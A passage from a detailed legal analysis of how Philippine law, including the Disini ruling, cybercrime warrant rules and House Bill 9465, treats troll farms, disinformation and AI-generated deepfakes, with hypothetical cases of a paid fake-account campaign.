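Candidates had to state in the material itself that they had used AI, explain how, and confirm that everyone depicted had consented. The resolution also required candidates, parties and anyone else running an account mainly for campaigning to register it. Two months later, Comelec exempted private individuals and organisations from registering (The Manila Times, *Comelec amends guidelines on use of social media*, 2024). Investigators thereby lost an easy way to catch anonymous influencers, who could no longer be at fault just for failing to register.

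These rules also had limited force. Comelec cannot create crimes by resolution, so it tied its list to an existing offence in the Omnibus Election Code. That offence covers false reports meant to disrupt an election or confuse voters about matters such as ballot printing, postponement or the location of polling places. A false story about a candidate's private life doesn't obviously fit. Comelec wrote only that the listed acts "may constitute" an election offence. It could demand that a platform remove content, but if the platform refused, it could only refer a complaint to another agency.

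The resolution no longer helps with most political deception. It covers only the 2025 national and local elections and the parliamentary elections in the Bangsamoro, an autonomous Muslim-majority region in the south. Comelec would have to extend it or adopt new rules for the 2028 presidential race. Even in 2025, it applied only to campaigns, but strategists told Ong and Cabañes that clients also hire them between elections.

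### What the Supreme Court struck down in 2014

The Cybercrime Prevention Act originally gave investigators much wider powers. The Supreme Court suspended the Act on 9 October 2012, less than a month after President Aquino signed it, while considering 15 petitions from journalists, bloggers, lawyers, activists and others. On 18 February 2014, in *Disini*, the Court upheld most of the Act, including the provision on identity theft and the higher penalties under section 6, but voided three provisions completely and three more in part.

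Section 12 had allowed police to collect traffic data in real time without a warrant. Traffic data are the details of a message other than its content, such as its origin, destination, time and size. The government compared them to the address on an envelope, which the sender cannot expect to keep private. The Supreme Court accepted this argument for a single message, and agreed that live collection could be necessary because offenders move between devices and locations. But it found that traffic data in bulk can reveal a person's close associations, religious views and political affiliations, and that people can reasonably expect to keep these private.

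The Court then found that section 12 was not narrow enough to justify the intrusion. Police needed only "due cause", a phrase with no settled meaning in Philippine law, and did not have to connect the collection to any particular crime. The Court likened this to a general search warrant, which the Constitution forbids. Section 12 covered only "specified communications", but the police would decide which ones. Nothing would stop officers who held the data from finding out who had sent the messages and what they contained, and the Court worried about leaks and extortion. The Solicitor General, who represents the government in court, admitted that the section gave internet users minimal protection.

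This part of the ruling matters for troll farm investigations because live traffic data could show that hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts are active from one office. The same data could also show which activists talk to each other. The ruling doesn't prevent Congress from creating a narrower power that requires a judge's approval, but a law that let the NBI monitor suspicious accounts on its own judgement would face the same objections.

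Section 19 had required the Justice Department to block any computer data that appeared at first sight to violate the Act. The Court found two constitutional violations. First, files can be private property, so blocking them amounts to a seizure, which requires a judge's warrant. Second, files can contain speech, and an official who could suppress speech because he thought it illegal would be "judge, jury, and executioner all rolled into one". Section 19 also left out the tests that Philippine courts apply to restrictions on speech, such as whether it creates a clear and present danger. Because section 6 brings in every crime in the penal code, the Department could have used the power over almost any alleged offence. Even the Solicitor General conceded that section 19 might be unconstitutional.

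The third provision the Court struck down was a ban on unsolicited commercial messages. The Court said advertising has less protection than other speech but is still a legitimate form of expression, and that recipients can delete messages they don't want.

The Court ruled that prosecutors cannot charge someone with libel under both the Act and the penal code for the same post, because that would be double jeopardy. It applied the same rule to online child pornography. It upheld the offence of online libel for the original author of a post but not for people who react to it. In the Court's example, a man puts up a notice saying "Armand is a thief!" and a colleague writes "I like this!" underneath, which does not make the colleague its author. Thousands of people may like or share such a post online, and the Court asked who would choose which of them should go to jail. It therefore voided the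 offence of aiding or abetting online libel. Someone who adds a new defamatory claim in a comment is still liable as its author.

The Court had ordinary users in mind, but troll farms also benefit from its ruling. A strategist can have one account post a defamatory claim and the rest like and share it, and only the first post is clearly libel. A prosecutor could argue that paid workers following a script are not simply reacting to what they read. That argument might work against whoever wrote the script, but is much less certain to work against a worker who only presses "share".

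### How investigators obtain data

To identify an account's owner, investigators usually need records held by the platform or internet provider. The Supreme Court set out the procedure in its *Rule on Cybercrime Warrants* (2018), which provides for four kinds of warrant:

- A disclosure warrant lets investigators order a person or company to hand over subscriber information, traffic data and other relevant records within 72 hours.
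- An interception warrant lets them listen to or record the content of communications as they happen.
- A search warrant for computer data lets them search a place, seize devices and examine them.
- An examination warrant lets them search a device they already hold lawfully, for example after an arrest.

The judge must question the applicant and any witnesses under oath. A warrant lasts up to ten days, and the judge can extend it by ten more. Investigators must deposit what they collect with the court. If they have intercepted someone's communications, they must tell that person within 30 days of reporting back to the court, and the person can then challenge the interception.

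Investigators can obtain stored traffic data with a disclosure warrant, but none of the four warrants expressly covers collecting live traffic data without content. This may be a gap left by *Disini*.

Without a warrant, investigators can read public posts and order a provider to preserve an account's content for six months, with one extension of six more. The order keeps the evidence from being deleted while they apply to a judge for a warrant to see it.

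Every warrant application must name a "probable offense", so the lack of a troll-farm offence matters most at this stage. Investigators who have noticed only that 200 accounts post the same slogans at the same times have no crime to name. But any crime in the penal code qualifies if it is committed with information technology, so a complaint about one stolen identity, or about false news under Article 154, could support a warrant for the account involved. Its login records might lead to other accounts, and investigators could then apply again. They cannot simply ask for the records of everyone who shared a post, because the application must describe the data in detail and explain why they are necessary.

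The choice of offence also affects which court investigators apply to for a warrant. For identity theft, forgery, fraud and online libel, they apply to special cybercrime courts, and those in eight cities can issue warrants enforceable throughout the country and abroad. For Article 154, they apply to ordinary regional trial courts, and the rule does not give those courts' warrants the same wider reach. The rule may be amended. In 2024, a group working on amendments asked for a circular clarifying which law enforcement authorities may apply for warrants, and the Office of the Court Administrator issued *OCA Circular No. 139-2024* (2024) in response.

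### Why the NBI depends on Meta

The rule treats any company that offers its services in the Philippines as a service provider, wherever it is based, but a warrant for a company abroad has to go through the Justice Department's Office of Cybercrime, under whatever international agreements apply. The main one is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Philippines joined in March 2018, according to a Council of Europe country profile (2020). Investigators can send requests through the convention, but this is slower than ordering a local company directly. A foreign government may also hesitate to help if the alleged crime looks like political speech.

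Removing content is even harder. Since the *Disini* ruling, the Justice Department cannot on its own authority order Meta to block anything. Investigators with a search warrant can make data inaccessible on a computer they have searched. This might work on an agency's laptops, but it is of little use against posts stored on Meta's servers overseas.

The NBI therefore reports accounts to Meta, which can close them under its own rules. This is often the quickest option, but Meta decides which reports to act on, and changes in its policies can make it less helpful. The bulk price of about 200 pesos per account also suggests that closed accounts are easy to replace.

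The arrangement probably hasn't done much about politics. A Daily Tribune columnist took Matibag's remarks to mean that the 2,000 accounts removed under him were scam accounts, and described the bureau as "basically toothless" against political operations. The examples Matibag gave fit that reading.

### An invented case: 200 fake accounts

Suppose that, between elections, a senator hires a marketing agency in Makati to damage a governor who may run against him. The agency creates 200 fake accounts. Thirty use the names and photographs of real teachers, and the rest use invented identities. After a month of praising the senator, one account posts a false claim that the governor stole typhoon relief money, and the other 199 share it. The agency then posts an AI-generated video in which the governor appears to accept a bribe.

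| What the agency or senator does | Chargeable now? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Creates 170 accounts with invented names and AI-generated faces | Probably not | The identities belong to nobody, though false SIM registration could be a separate offence |
| Creates 30 accounts in the names of real teachers | Yes | Identity theft, with a lower penalty if it has caused no damage |
| Makes the 200 accounts praise the senator and like each other's posts | No | No statute covers coordination or hidden sponsorship outside an election |
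| Posts the claim about relief money | Yes | Online libel, if the author knew it was false or seriously doubted it |
| Uses the other 199 accounts to share the claim | Probably not | *Disini* protects people who share a libellous post, and no court is known to have made an exception for paid workers |
| Posts the bribery video | Yes, as libel | Forgery is doubtful because the agency wants to influence opinion and has no legal use for the video |
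| Pays the agency | Only with proof of a crime | Prosecutors would have to show that the senator ordered the libel or knowingly helped with the identity theft |

Article 154 is a possible extra charge for the claim about relief money, but not a strong one, because the claim harms the governor more than public order or the State. The charge would fit well if the accounts had falsely announced that the government was about to close the banks.

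The investigation would probably begin with a complaint from the governor or one of the teachers. The NBI could order Meta to preserve the accounts, obtain a disclosure warrant for the ones involved, and use the login records to find the agency's office. A search there might turn up the spreadsheet of accounts, the burner phones and the script. The search would be much less likely to reveal the senator's name if he paid through an intermediary and a temporary company, as some strategists say their clients do. If he used public money or his own office staff, anti-graft laws might apply regardless of what was in the posts.

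A more careful agency could avoid nearly all of this. It would invent all 200 identities and register the SIM cards properly, then flood the governor's page with comments calling her weak and unpopular. The comments would still mislead readers about how many people disliked her, but investigators would have no obvious offence to start from.

If the agency had done the same things during the 2025 campaign, Resolution 11064 would have covered the fake accounts, the false claim and the video, but prosecutors would still have had to persuade a court that these acts amounted to an election offence.

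### What the NBI said and did in 2025

The NBI took a very different position a year before Matibag's request. Jaime Santiago, then its director, said that people were free to criticise the government but that spreading false information was a crime (ABS-CBN, *NBI: Criticism welcome, but 'fake news' is a crime*). In March 2025 he said the bureau had already identified several trolls and their supposed links to prominent people (SunStar, *NBI zeroes in on fake news bloggers, trolls*, 2025). He also confirmed that it would watch for deepfakes and fake news during the midterm campaign (Villeza, *NBI monitoring users of deepfakes in campaign*). Evidently the bureau did not think it needed a new law to monitor public posts.

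Santiago overstated Philippine law, which has no general crime of saying something false. Senator Jinggoy Estrada's bill, *Criminalizing the Creation and Dissemination of Fake News* (2022), proposed adding one to the Cybercrime Prevention Act, but its last recorded step was a working group in February 2023. To bring a case over a false post, the NBI has to find another offence that fits.

The NBI's best-known attempt concerned the "polvoron" video, named after a powdery sweet, which appeared to show President Marcos snorting white powder. In April 2025 the NBI filed complaints of inciting to sedition against Harry Roque, a former spokesman for President Duterte, and Claire Contreras, a US-based vlogger known as Maharlika. Contreras also faced complaints of online libel, computer-related forgery and unlawful publication under Article 154, according to GMA News' *NBI files inciting to sedition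 raps vs. Harry Roque, vlogger Maharlika*.

Inciting to sedition covers, among other things, speeches, writings, cartoons and other representations that tend to disturb or obstruct officials in their work. The NBI used the charge in 2019, when it filed a complaint against a man accused of sharing links to anonymous videos, according to the Philippine Star's *Inciting to sedition rap filed vs 'sharer' of 'Bikoy' videos* (2019). The *Disini* ruling protects people who share libellous posts, but it did not extend that protection to sedition. This makes the charge easier to bring against people who share content and easier to misuse against critics.

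The forgery complaint against Contreras looks weaker. The NBI first said its analysis showed that the man in the video was not Marcos, and Santiago later said the video was AI-generated. Either finding would help show that the video was misleading, but neither shows that its maker wanted anyone to rely on it for legal purposes.

Roque welcomed the complaint as a chance for Marcos to disprove the drug allegations in court, ABS-CBN reported in *NBI chief confirms charges against Maharlika, Roque over 'polvoron video'*. Contreras said truth was her defence, according to the Philippine news site KAMI. The month before, Santiago had said the bureau would ask Interpol to help with people who posted false stories from abroad. He had named Contreras in particular, according to VERA Files in *Circulating video of NBI director on arresting Filipinos abroad needs context*.

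It is unclear what became of the complaints. The NBI sent them to the Prosecutor General and recommended filing charges, as Villeza (2025) reported in *Roque, vlogger face sedition raps*, so they were not yet criminal cases in court. Under rules adopted in 2024, prosecutors need evidence that gives a reasonable certainty of conviction, a standard the Supreme Court has upheld, according to the law firm SyCipLaw's *From Probable Cause to Reasonable Certainty*. The complaints therefore show which laws the NBI thought it could use, but not whether prosecutions under those laws would have succeeded.

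The bureau used a similar combination of charges in a complaint against four vloggers over a spliced video about Santiago himself, citing false names, unlawful publication, inciting to sedition and "intriguing against honor", an offence that covers malicious gossip. Asia News Network's *Philippines' primary investigation agency files cases vs vloggers outside country for disinformation* reported that all the charges relied on section 6 for a higher penalty. These complaints were against people accused of making or spreading particular content, and did not name a public relations firm or a paying client.

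Before he took over the NBI, Matibag, as acting Cabinet secretary, asked the Supreme Court to disbar Roque over the same video, according to Bombo Radyo's *Disbarment Complaint Filed Against Atty. Harry Roque Over Malicious Facebook Post*. Since he knew that case well, he could hardly have thought that existing law couldn't be used against individual posts, so his later remark about having no legal basis makes most sense if he meant networks.

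### How large is the gap?

The gap is fairly narrow but important. Nartatez, the police chief, described it better than Matibag when he said that existing laws were usable but often not enough. The law lacks an offence that covers the organiser of a deceptive network even if none of its posts is criminal. Such an offence would let investigators apply for a warrant early, when the only evidence is that many accounts are behaving alike.

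It would not solve the NBI's other problems. Platform records would still be abroad, and clients would still hide their payments. A new law could help with the payments by requiring people to disclose who funds political content, without making any false statement a crime.

The Constitution also limits what Congress can punish. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on unwanted advertising, and political speech has more protection than advertising, so a law against mass political posting would probably fail too. An offence has a better chance if prosecutors must prove that the organiser used false identities to deceive people, because the Court has already accepted that the State can punish the misuse of identities.

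## What would the House bill make a crime?

HB 9465 would make it a crime to spread false information, or to pay for or direct its spread, with the intention of seriously harming the public or threatening national security. The bill has separate offences for troll networks, deceptive AI media, covert foreign operations and impersonation. But the threshold of harm is so high that much of what Philippine troll farms do would probably stay legal. For example, it would be hard to convict an agency that used fake accounts only to make one politician look popular and a rival look weak.

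Human Rights Watch quotes the bill most fully, from the version that passed second reading on 26 May. Members cannot change a bill at third reading, so the version the House passed on 3 June should have the same wording. Press summaries paraphrase the bill and disagree in several places.

### The main offence

The main offence would be to "publish, disseminate, finance, direct or materially assist in the dissemination of false information". "Finance" and "direct" cover clients and strategists, even if they post nothing themselves. "Materially assist" is broader and could cover a freelancer who edits a video or a supplier of SIM cards. GMA News lists "creating" false information but not publishing it. The difference could matter to someone who writes a story and leaves the posting to others, though "materially assist" would probably cover them anyway. According to Digital Policy Alert, the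 prohibition applies to companies as well as people.

The bill's main offence does not require coordination, so one person with one account could commit it. House Speaker Faustino Dy III, however, described the bill's targets as "deliberate and coordinated efforts" to deceive the public, according to Manila Bulletin's *House OKs anti-fake news, troll farms bill on 3rd reading* (2026).

Under the bill, prosecutors would also have to prove that the accused had "actual knowledge of [the content's] falsity or reckless disregard for its truth". Cepeda wrote that a conviction needs actual knowledge, but the bill almost certainly covers reckless disregard too, because Lordan Suan, who chairs the House public information committee and sponsored the measure, included it when he explained the offence to the House. His explanation appears in MEXC's *Sandro Marcos’ anti-disinfo bill is revised but fears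 linger* (2026), a repost of a Rappler article.

If the courts borrowed the serious-doubt test from libel cases about public figures, a person who posted a false story could be guilty only if they at least suspected it was false, so carelessness would not be enough. The summary in Manila Bulletin's *Fake news peddlers beware* (2026) also includes the words "knowingly and willfully", which fit poorly with recklessness. A court might reconcile the two by deciding that "knowingly" describes the act of posting.

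The accused must also have had "specific intent" to cause verifiable public harm or a serious threat to national security. In criminal law this usually means the person was aiming at that result, not merely that they should have foreseen it. Suppose a man hears a rumour that a bank is about to fail. He doubts it, but posts it as fact because he wants customers to panic and withdraw their money, so he has the necessary intent. A customer who posts the same rumour to warn her friends does not. A vlogger who posts it for the advertising revenue could argue that he wanted views and did not care what happened to the bank.

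Verifiable public harm must be "material" and "concrete", and offence or confusion alone does not count. Human Rights Watch lists the bill's examples:

- an imminent or demonstrable risk to life
- substantial and measurable economic harm
- obstruction of critical public services or infrastructure, including essential government functions

Under the bill, harm "may include" these things, so a court could accept others. But the list does not include damage to a politician's reputation or an unfairly lost election. This is odd, because the sponsors say they want to dismantle networks that interfere in national elections.

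It is less clear whether the harm has to happen. The quoted text requires only that the accused intended it, so a false post that nobody believed could be a crime. Suan told the House that prosecutors would also need to show "a demonstrable nexus", or link, to public harm or a national security threat. That requirement would protect a person whose post had no realistic chance of doing damage. If the courts find the text unclear, they may consider what Suan said as its sponsor, but they do not have to follow him.

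The alternative, a serious threat to national security, may be easier to allege because the examples of material harm do not apply to it. During the debate, left-wing members asked what would stop a government from defining such a threat to suit itself.

### "False information" and "disinformation"

The bill defines both terms, and Bulatlat's *Swift dev’t of anti-disinformation bill alarms groups* (2026) gives the definitions in some detail. Bulatlat is an alternative news site in a media network that opposes the bill, but its account of the definitions is descriptive and other reports do not contradict it.

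By that account, false information is anything invented, manipulated or "presented as fact with the intent to mislead the public". The bill defines "disinformation" as false or misleading factual claims that a person creates, materially alters or spreads "with knowledge of falsity". Most deliberate lies meet both definitions, but some statements meet only one, because the first depends on intent to mislead and the second on knowing that the information is false.

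| Example | False information? | Disinformation? |
|---|---|---|
| A strategist invents a story that the government will close the banks tomorrow | Yes | Yes |
| A supporter presents a photograph of a protest abroad as a rally for Duterte, knowing that it is not | Yes | Yes |
| A blogger posts someone else's invented story as fact, suspecting that it is untrue | Probably | Probably not, because the blogger does not know it is false |
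| A campaign publishes an accurate crime figure, chosen to give a misleading picture | Possibly, on a literal reading | Doubtful, because the figure is true |
| A commenter calls a governor weak | No | No |

The fourth example shows a weakness in the drafting. Under a literal reading, true information can count as "false information" if someone presents it as fact in order to mislead. The definition of disinformation has a similar problem, since it includes "misleading" information but requires the person to know of its "falsity". Suan said that the bill "does not punish falsehood alone", which implies that there must be a falsehood, and a court would probably require one.

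The choice of term affects how much prosecutors have to prove. The main offence uses "false information" and requires only recklessness. The offence on foreign operations uses "disinformation", so it should require actual knowledge, even though the sponsors consider foreign operations a more serious threat. For impersonation, the Manila Bulletin refers to disinformation, but Bulatlat refers to false information.

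### Troll networks, foreign operations and impersonation

The offence on troll networks is the closest to Matibag's request, but the reports describe it differently. Rappler says the bill bans troll farms that engage in coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Bulatlat describes a ban on financing or operating a network to spread the false information covered by the main offence. The Manila Bulletin says the ban covers networks and "deceptive digital operations" meant to manipulate public discourse, deceive the public and cause concrete harm or national security risks.

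A simple ban would be by far the strongest of these, but it is also the least likely. Suan said that the bill as a whole requires a link to harm, and a news summary can easily leave out a condition. Choosing between the other two is harder, and the choice matters when a network posts only opinions.

The foreign offence covers people who spread disinformation on behalf of a foreign state, intelligence service, military actor or foreign-funded covert operation. It also covers people acting "in coordination with" one, or under its substantial direction or control. Coordination is the loosest of these links, because a person can coordinate with an embassy without taking its money or orders. Human Rights Watch worries that the clause could apply to people who share information about legitimate meetings with foreign officials.

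The Manila Bulletin reports that the disinformation must also pose a serious threat to national security. The bill probably would not cover the posts of "Vince Dimaano", the fake account that Reuters traced to InfinitUs and the Chinese embassy. The account's praise for China was opinion, and although its name and photograph deceived readers about who was speaking, a false identity does not obviously make the message disinformation. The bill would be much more likely to cover a fabricated report that Philippine ships had fired first in a confrontation at sea.

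The impersonation offence would cover anyone who poses as a real person, government agency, election body, court, police force, emergency service, public health authority, school or media organisation, and uses the false identity to spread disinformation that causes public harm or threatens national security. Identity theft is already an offence and has no such disinformation condition, so it would remain the easier charge when an operator copies a teacher's profile. The new offence would be more useful against fake pages for institutions, such as a weather bureau page with a false report that a typhoon has changed course. It would not apply to accounts for invented people, which make up most of the accounts in a careful operation.

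Some impersonation that worries the public has little to do with politics. The Inquirer editorial *A measure to fight disinformation* (2026) supports the bill partly because scammers have used images of business leaders and the central bank governor to promote fake investments. If enough people lost money, their losses could count as substantial economic harm, but prosecutors can already charge the scammers with fraud.

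### The penalties

A person guilty of the main offence would face six to 12 years in prison and a fine of 500,000 to 2 million pesos (about US$8,000 to US$32,500). The prison term is the same as for identity theft, and the 12-year maximum is twice the maximum for publishing false news online under Article 154 of the penal code. Reports give only this range for individuals, so it is unclear whether someone who runs a network or works for a foreign state would face a longer sentence than someone who posts alone.

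Human Rights Watch and GMA News both say the fine would be added to a prison sentence, while Bulatlat gives the penalty as prison, a fine, "or both". The difference would matter to a low-paid account operator, because under Bulatlat's version a judge could impose only a fine. The Human Rights Watch and GMA News version is more likely to be right, since two separate accounts support it and one comes from an organisation that studied the wording closely.

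It is also unclear whether journalists would face heavier penalties. Chua's *More moves to regulate online disinformation* (2026) found that several bills before the present Congress would make being a journalist an aggravating circumstance, which leads to the maximum penalty. CMFR's *How the anti-disinformation bill poses a danger to press freedom* reports a similar warning from Carlo Nazareno of the advocacy group Democracy.net.ph, who said the bill treats being a "media personality" this way. Nazareno also criticised a council that appears only in the Senate version, so he may have meant that version here too. Human Rights Watch did not raise the point in its criticism of HB 9465, although it would have been an obvious objection.

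### The exemptions

HB 9465 exempts several kinds of speech from punishment, including political opinions, satire, journalism, editorial judgment, whistleblowing and commentary. It also exempts academic, artistic and religious expression, and criticism of the government, officials and candidates. Another passage protects "legitimate political organizing or online advocacy".

These exemptions would give most honest speakers little protection beyond what the elements of the offence already provide. A reporter who gets a story wrong has usually not set out to endanger lives or damage the economy, and would be innocent even without an exemption for journalism. The list could still help a defence lawyer argue that a case should never reach trial. It could also make prosecution harder, since a paid influencer might describe a fabricated story as commentary. The courts would probably rule that this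 description does not protect a false factual claim.

Some exemptions have conditions. The bill protects good-faith errors that are "subsequently corrected", so a newsroom that never noticed its mistake could not rely on that clause. Prosecutors would still have to prove recklessness and intent. The bill also protects expression "clearly identified as humor or creative content". An unlabeled parody may not qualify, but it could still count as satire, which is exempt without that condition.

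The bill is more lenient toward people who share content. Under the wording in the MEXC repost, a person is not liable for "mere liking, sharing, forwarding, or reposting" unless they actually know the content is false and specifically intend to cause verifiable public harm. Recklessness is therefore enough to convict the person who first publishes a story, but apparently not people who only pass it on. The Manila Bulletin adds that prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a sharer knowingly and materially took part.

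HB 9465 would still go further than current libel law, since *Disini* left it doubtful whether prosecutors could charge paid workers for sharing a post. The bill would let them charge a worker who shared a false story as part of a plan to cause public harm, if they could prove what the worker knew and wanted.

### The 200 accounts under the bill

In the invented case of the 200 fake accounts, a senator hires an agency to damage a governor, and the accounts spread a false claim that the governor stole typhoon relief money. This would probably not count as the main offence, because the agency wants to ruin the governor's reputation, which is not among the bill's examples of public harm. A prosecutor could argue that the agency meant to obstruct the delivery of relief, but nothing in the case suggests that the senator wanted this. The governor would still have a good libel complaint.

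The result changes if the agency tells a more dangerous lie. Suppose it claims that the governor's relief packs contain poisoned rice, hoping that evacuees will refuse them and her relief effort will collapse. This lie would put lives at risk and obstruct a public service.

| Person | Guilty over the poisoned-rice story? | What prosecutors would find difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The senator who pays | Yes, if he knew of the plan and wanted the relief effort to fail | Tracing the payment and proving what he knew |
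| The strategist who writes the story and assigns the posts | Yes | Finding the script and linking it to the strategist |
| The agency, as a company | Probably | Proving that the company was responsible for what its staff did |
| An operator who shares the story from 40 accounts for a wage | Only if the operator knew it was false and intended the harm | Showing that the operator wanted more than the wage |
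| A resident who believes the story and shares it | No | |
| A rival's supporter who doubts the story but shares it anyway | Probably not | The sharing rule appears to require actual knowledge |

The strategist would face the most legal risk under HB 9465. This would improve on existing law, which has few offences that fit the person in charge. The bill would change the senator's position less. The words "finance" and "direct" describe exactly what he does, but if he told the agency only to "deal with" the governor, prosecutors would struggle to prove that he knew about the rice. Paying through an intermediary would also protect him much as it does now.

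The operator's case would depend on evidence from inside the agency. Messages that joked about evacuees going hungry would help prove intent. An operator who received a list of links each morning and reposted them without reading much would have a reasonable defence.

### When the messages are true or only opinions

If the same agency posted only hostile opinions about the governor, under invented names, the main offence would not apply. The comments would not be false information, and the bill expressly protects political opinions and criticism of officials.

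The network offence might cover the agency, depending on its exact wording. If Bulatlat's description is right, the network must spread false information, so the offence would not cover the agency. If the Manila Bulletin's is right, the fake identities could count as deception, since readers would think that 200 separate people disliked the governor. But the operation would also have to be aimed at concrete harm or a national security risk, and making a governor unpopular is neither.

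Much the same applies to true statements. If the governor did take nine days to reach the worst-hit town, the agency could repeat this from 200 accounts without committing the main offence. It would be at risk only if "false information" is read literally, since that reading can include a true statement meant to mislead.

The two descriptions of the network offence would lead to different results in a few cases. For example, 200 accounts in the names of invented nurses might all write that they would never let their own children have a certain vaccine. Each comment is arguably an opinion, but the network may be trying to cause deaths. The organisers could be guilty under the Manila Bulletin's description, but under Bulatlat's, prosecutors would first have to show that the nurses' invented jobs and experiences counted as false information.

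The bill would therefore probably not cover several of the campaigns that researchers have documented. The ChatGPT comments that OpenAI linked to Comm&Sense mostly praised Marcos or mocked Sara Duterte. The team that promoted a candidate as a reincarnated president made a claim that nobody could disprove. Unless HB 9465 contains the simple ban that Rappler described, it would leave most of the gap in existing law.

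### How the bill changed

House members had tried to outlaw troll farms before. Manila Bulletin (2024) reported that Representatives Margarita Nograles-Almario and Cheeno Almario filed House Bill 11178, the Anti-Troll Farm and Election Disinformation Act, in December 2024. It was narrower than HB 9465 in that it dealt with campaigns against political candidates during the election season. But it addressed elections directly, whereas the harm threshold in HB 9465 does not specifically mention them. HB 11178 did not become law before that Congress ended in mid-2025.

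Sandro Marcos filed his own bill, House Bill 2697, at the start of the next Congress. The Speaker supported it, according to Newswav's *Marcos Jr. advocates for a balanced anti-fake news law*. The bill defined "fake news" as false or misleading information that someone presents as fact and spreads deliberately and maliciously to mislead the public. To qualify, the information only had to be of a kind that "may sow confusion, incite hatred or violence, or disrupt public order".

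Almost any false story may sow confusion, so confusion was a low threshold. The substitute bill instead states that confusion alone is not public harm. It also drops the term "fake news" in favor of "disinformation", which researchers prefer. Marcos's original mentioned verifiable public harm and threats to national security, but the substitute requires prosecutors to prove them and adds safeguards.

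These changes make the main offence much narrower. Nikko Balbedina, an editor at the news site PressOne.ph who served on the bill's technical working group, called the improvements "significant". He still considered the bill problematic because its punitive approach would make it easy to misuse.

The substitute bill also absorbed other members' proposals. Rappler counted 16 bills besides Marcos's, filed by around two dozen lawmakers. Bulatlat and Digital Policy Alert counted 16 in total, and Bulatlat included Marcos's among them. The merger may help explain why the bill combines criminal offences with a long list of duties for platforms, and why it has two overlapping definitions of falsehood.

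### Does the bill give the NBI what it asked for?

The Inquirer editorial described the NBI and the police as vocal supporters of HB 9465. Matibag did not mention the bill in his published remarks of 23 May, so the newspaper may have treated his general request as support for it. The bill would only partly meet that request.

The bill comes closest to the NBI's request on prosecution. Matibag wanted legal cover to go after networks, and HB 9465 has one offence that explicitly covers them and another that covers people who finance or direct false information. But prosecutors would probably also have to prove that the organisers intended to cause serious harm, not just to make a storyline look credible.

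Matibag objected to AI likenesses on privacy grounds. The bill's synthetic media offence concerns deceiving and harming the public, so it would do little to protect someone who objected to a harmless AI portrait.

The bill does not appear to give the NBI any new power to monitor accounts. The House sponsors do not mention one in their public explanations, and neither does Human Rights Watch in its criticisms. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) would oversee platforms. Cybercrime authorities may help enforce the law, but that would not in itself allow them to watch people before a crime is suspected.

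The human rights group Karapatan disagrees. In *Sandro Marcos’ bill on digital media strengthens State censorship*, its secretary-general, Cristina Palabay, warned that the bill lets the executive "closely monitor, decide on and remove content" without court orders. She did not identify the clause. She may have meant the requirements that large platforms open their internal data to support "oversight and audits" and deal with the DICT on takedown requests. Human Rights Watch criticised the data clause for not specifying safeguards for personal information. Officials could use this access to monitor individual users, but the power would belong to the DICT, and the NBI would have to obtain the data from it.

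The bill could help investigators indirectly by adding several offences that they could name when they apply for a cybercrime warrant. An investigator who found 200 accounts spreading the story about poisoned rice could ask a judge for their login records on that basis. If the accounts were only posting the same slogans, the investigator would still have little to show a judge, because slogans are not evidence of a plan to cause public harm.

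The government is already looking for false stories without a new law. In March 2026 the Presidential Communications Office began an anti-fake news campaign with major newspapers, and later opened a desk where the public can report suspicious content, according to Chua. By May it had referred several cases to the Justice Department. Government agencies also agreed in April to work together to detect, investigate and prosecute deliberate online falsehoods under existing laws, Manila Bulletin (2026) reported. If Matibag meant only reading public posts, the NBI hardly needs HB 9465 for that. If he meant access to live traffic data or private groups, he would need a different bill that met the Supreme Court's objections in *Disini*.

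## How would AI-generated images, video and audio be treated?

HB 9465 would punish someone for releasing an AI-generated clip only if they meant to cause serious public harm or threaten national security. Matibag, by contrast, wanted Congress to regulate AI portrayals of real people because they may violate privacy, "whether the AI portrayal of you is good or bad", according to *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes*. A law based on his remark could protect the person in a clip even if the clip fooled nobody.

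Matibag did not say exactly what he would ban. The closest proposals in Congress would require the consent of the person shown, so the law he wants would probably require it too.

### The rule in HB 9465

According to Manila Bulletin's report on the second reading, which describes the offence most fully, it covers "synthetic or materially manipulated media", including images, video and audio made or altered with AI. The clip need not show a real person, so an invented video of a dam bursting would count. AI may not be essential either. Splicing two genuine recordings to reverse a speaker's meaning is probably material manipulation, while brightening a photograph is not. A genuine photograph with a false caption isn't manipulated media, though it could still be false information.

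By the same account, prosecutors would have to prove that the accused released the clip without adequate disclosure, knew it was deceptive, and specifically intended to cause public harm or threaten national security. Bulatlat also links undisclosed media to harm. But the Rappler article that MEXC reposted describes a ban on manipulated content released without adequate disclosure "or created to cause harm". Under that wording, an unlabelled joke picture of the president on a water buffalo could be a crime even if nobody intended harm. The Manila Bulletin's version is more likely to be accurate, because it matches what Suan told the House about intent and harm.

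If so, the offence adds little to the rest of the bill. Someone who releases a fabricated video to start a bank run is already spreading false information with the necessary intent. The main offence is also slightly easier to prove, since recklessness about the truth is enough. The separate offence might still help against a defendant who argues that a video without a caption makes no factual claim.

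It is also unclear what "adequate" disclosure means. A creator might put a notice on the image or video itself, in the caption or in a hashtag, but a notice in the caption is lost when someone downloads and reposts the video. The DICT or the courts would probably have to decide which of these is enough.

Senate Bills 758 and 1714 are more specific. They would require videos to carry text at the top for their full length, a spoken statement, and an icon or link, according to MEXC's *How Congress is looking to regulate deepfakes* (2026), another Rappler repost. Sound recordings longer than two minutes would need a warning in every two-minute period. These rules leave less room for argument, but they would make a ten-second parody almost unwatchable.

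### What the person shown can already do

The Data Privacy Act of 2012 already gives people some of the protection Matibag wanted. On 11 August 2026 the National Privacy Commission, which enforces the Act, warned that using a real person's face or likeness in AI-generated media counts as processing personal data. Creating or sharing such media without a lawful basis may lead to criminal, civil and administrative liability, according to MLex's *Philippines' privacy watchdog warns over AI likenesses* (2026). The Commission also said a clip showing someone doing or saying something they never did or said is false personal data, so the person can seek its removal.

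*Using real person's face, likeness in AI media is illegal* (Ramirez, 2026) made the warning sound stricter than it was by reporting it as a general rule against using someone's face. Consent is only one lawful basis under the Act, which also allows some processing for legitimate interests. *Saving face* (Divina, 2026) more carefully described a possible violation where there is no lawful basis or consent.

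The Commission had already moved in this direction in December 2024, when it issued the *Guidelines on the Application of Republic Act No. 10173* (2024), which apply the Act to AI systems that process personal data. A later advisory on data scraping, the automated copying of information from websites, rejected the idea that people consent to any use of what they post publicly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Philippines NPC tightens rules on data scraping* (2026). Deepfake makers often start from public photographs, so privacy law may cover some copying that *Disini* excluded from identity theft.

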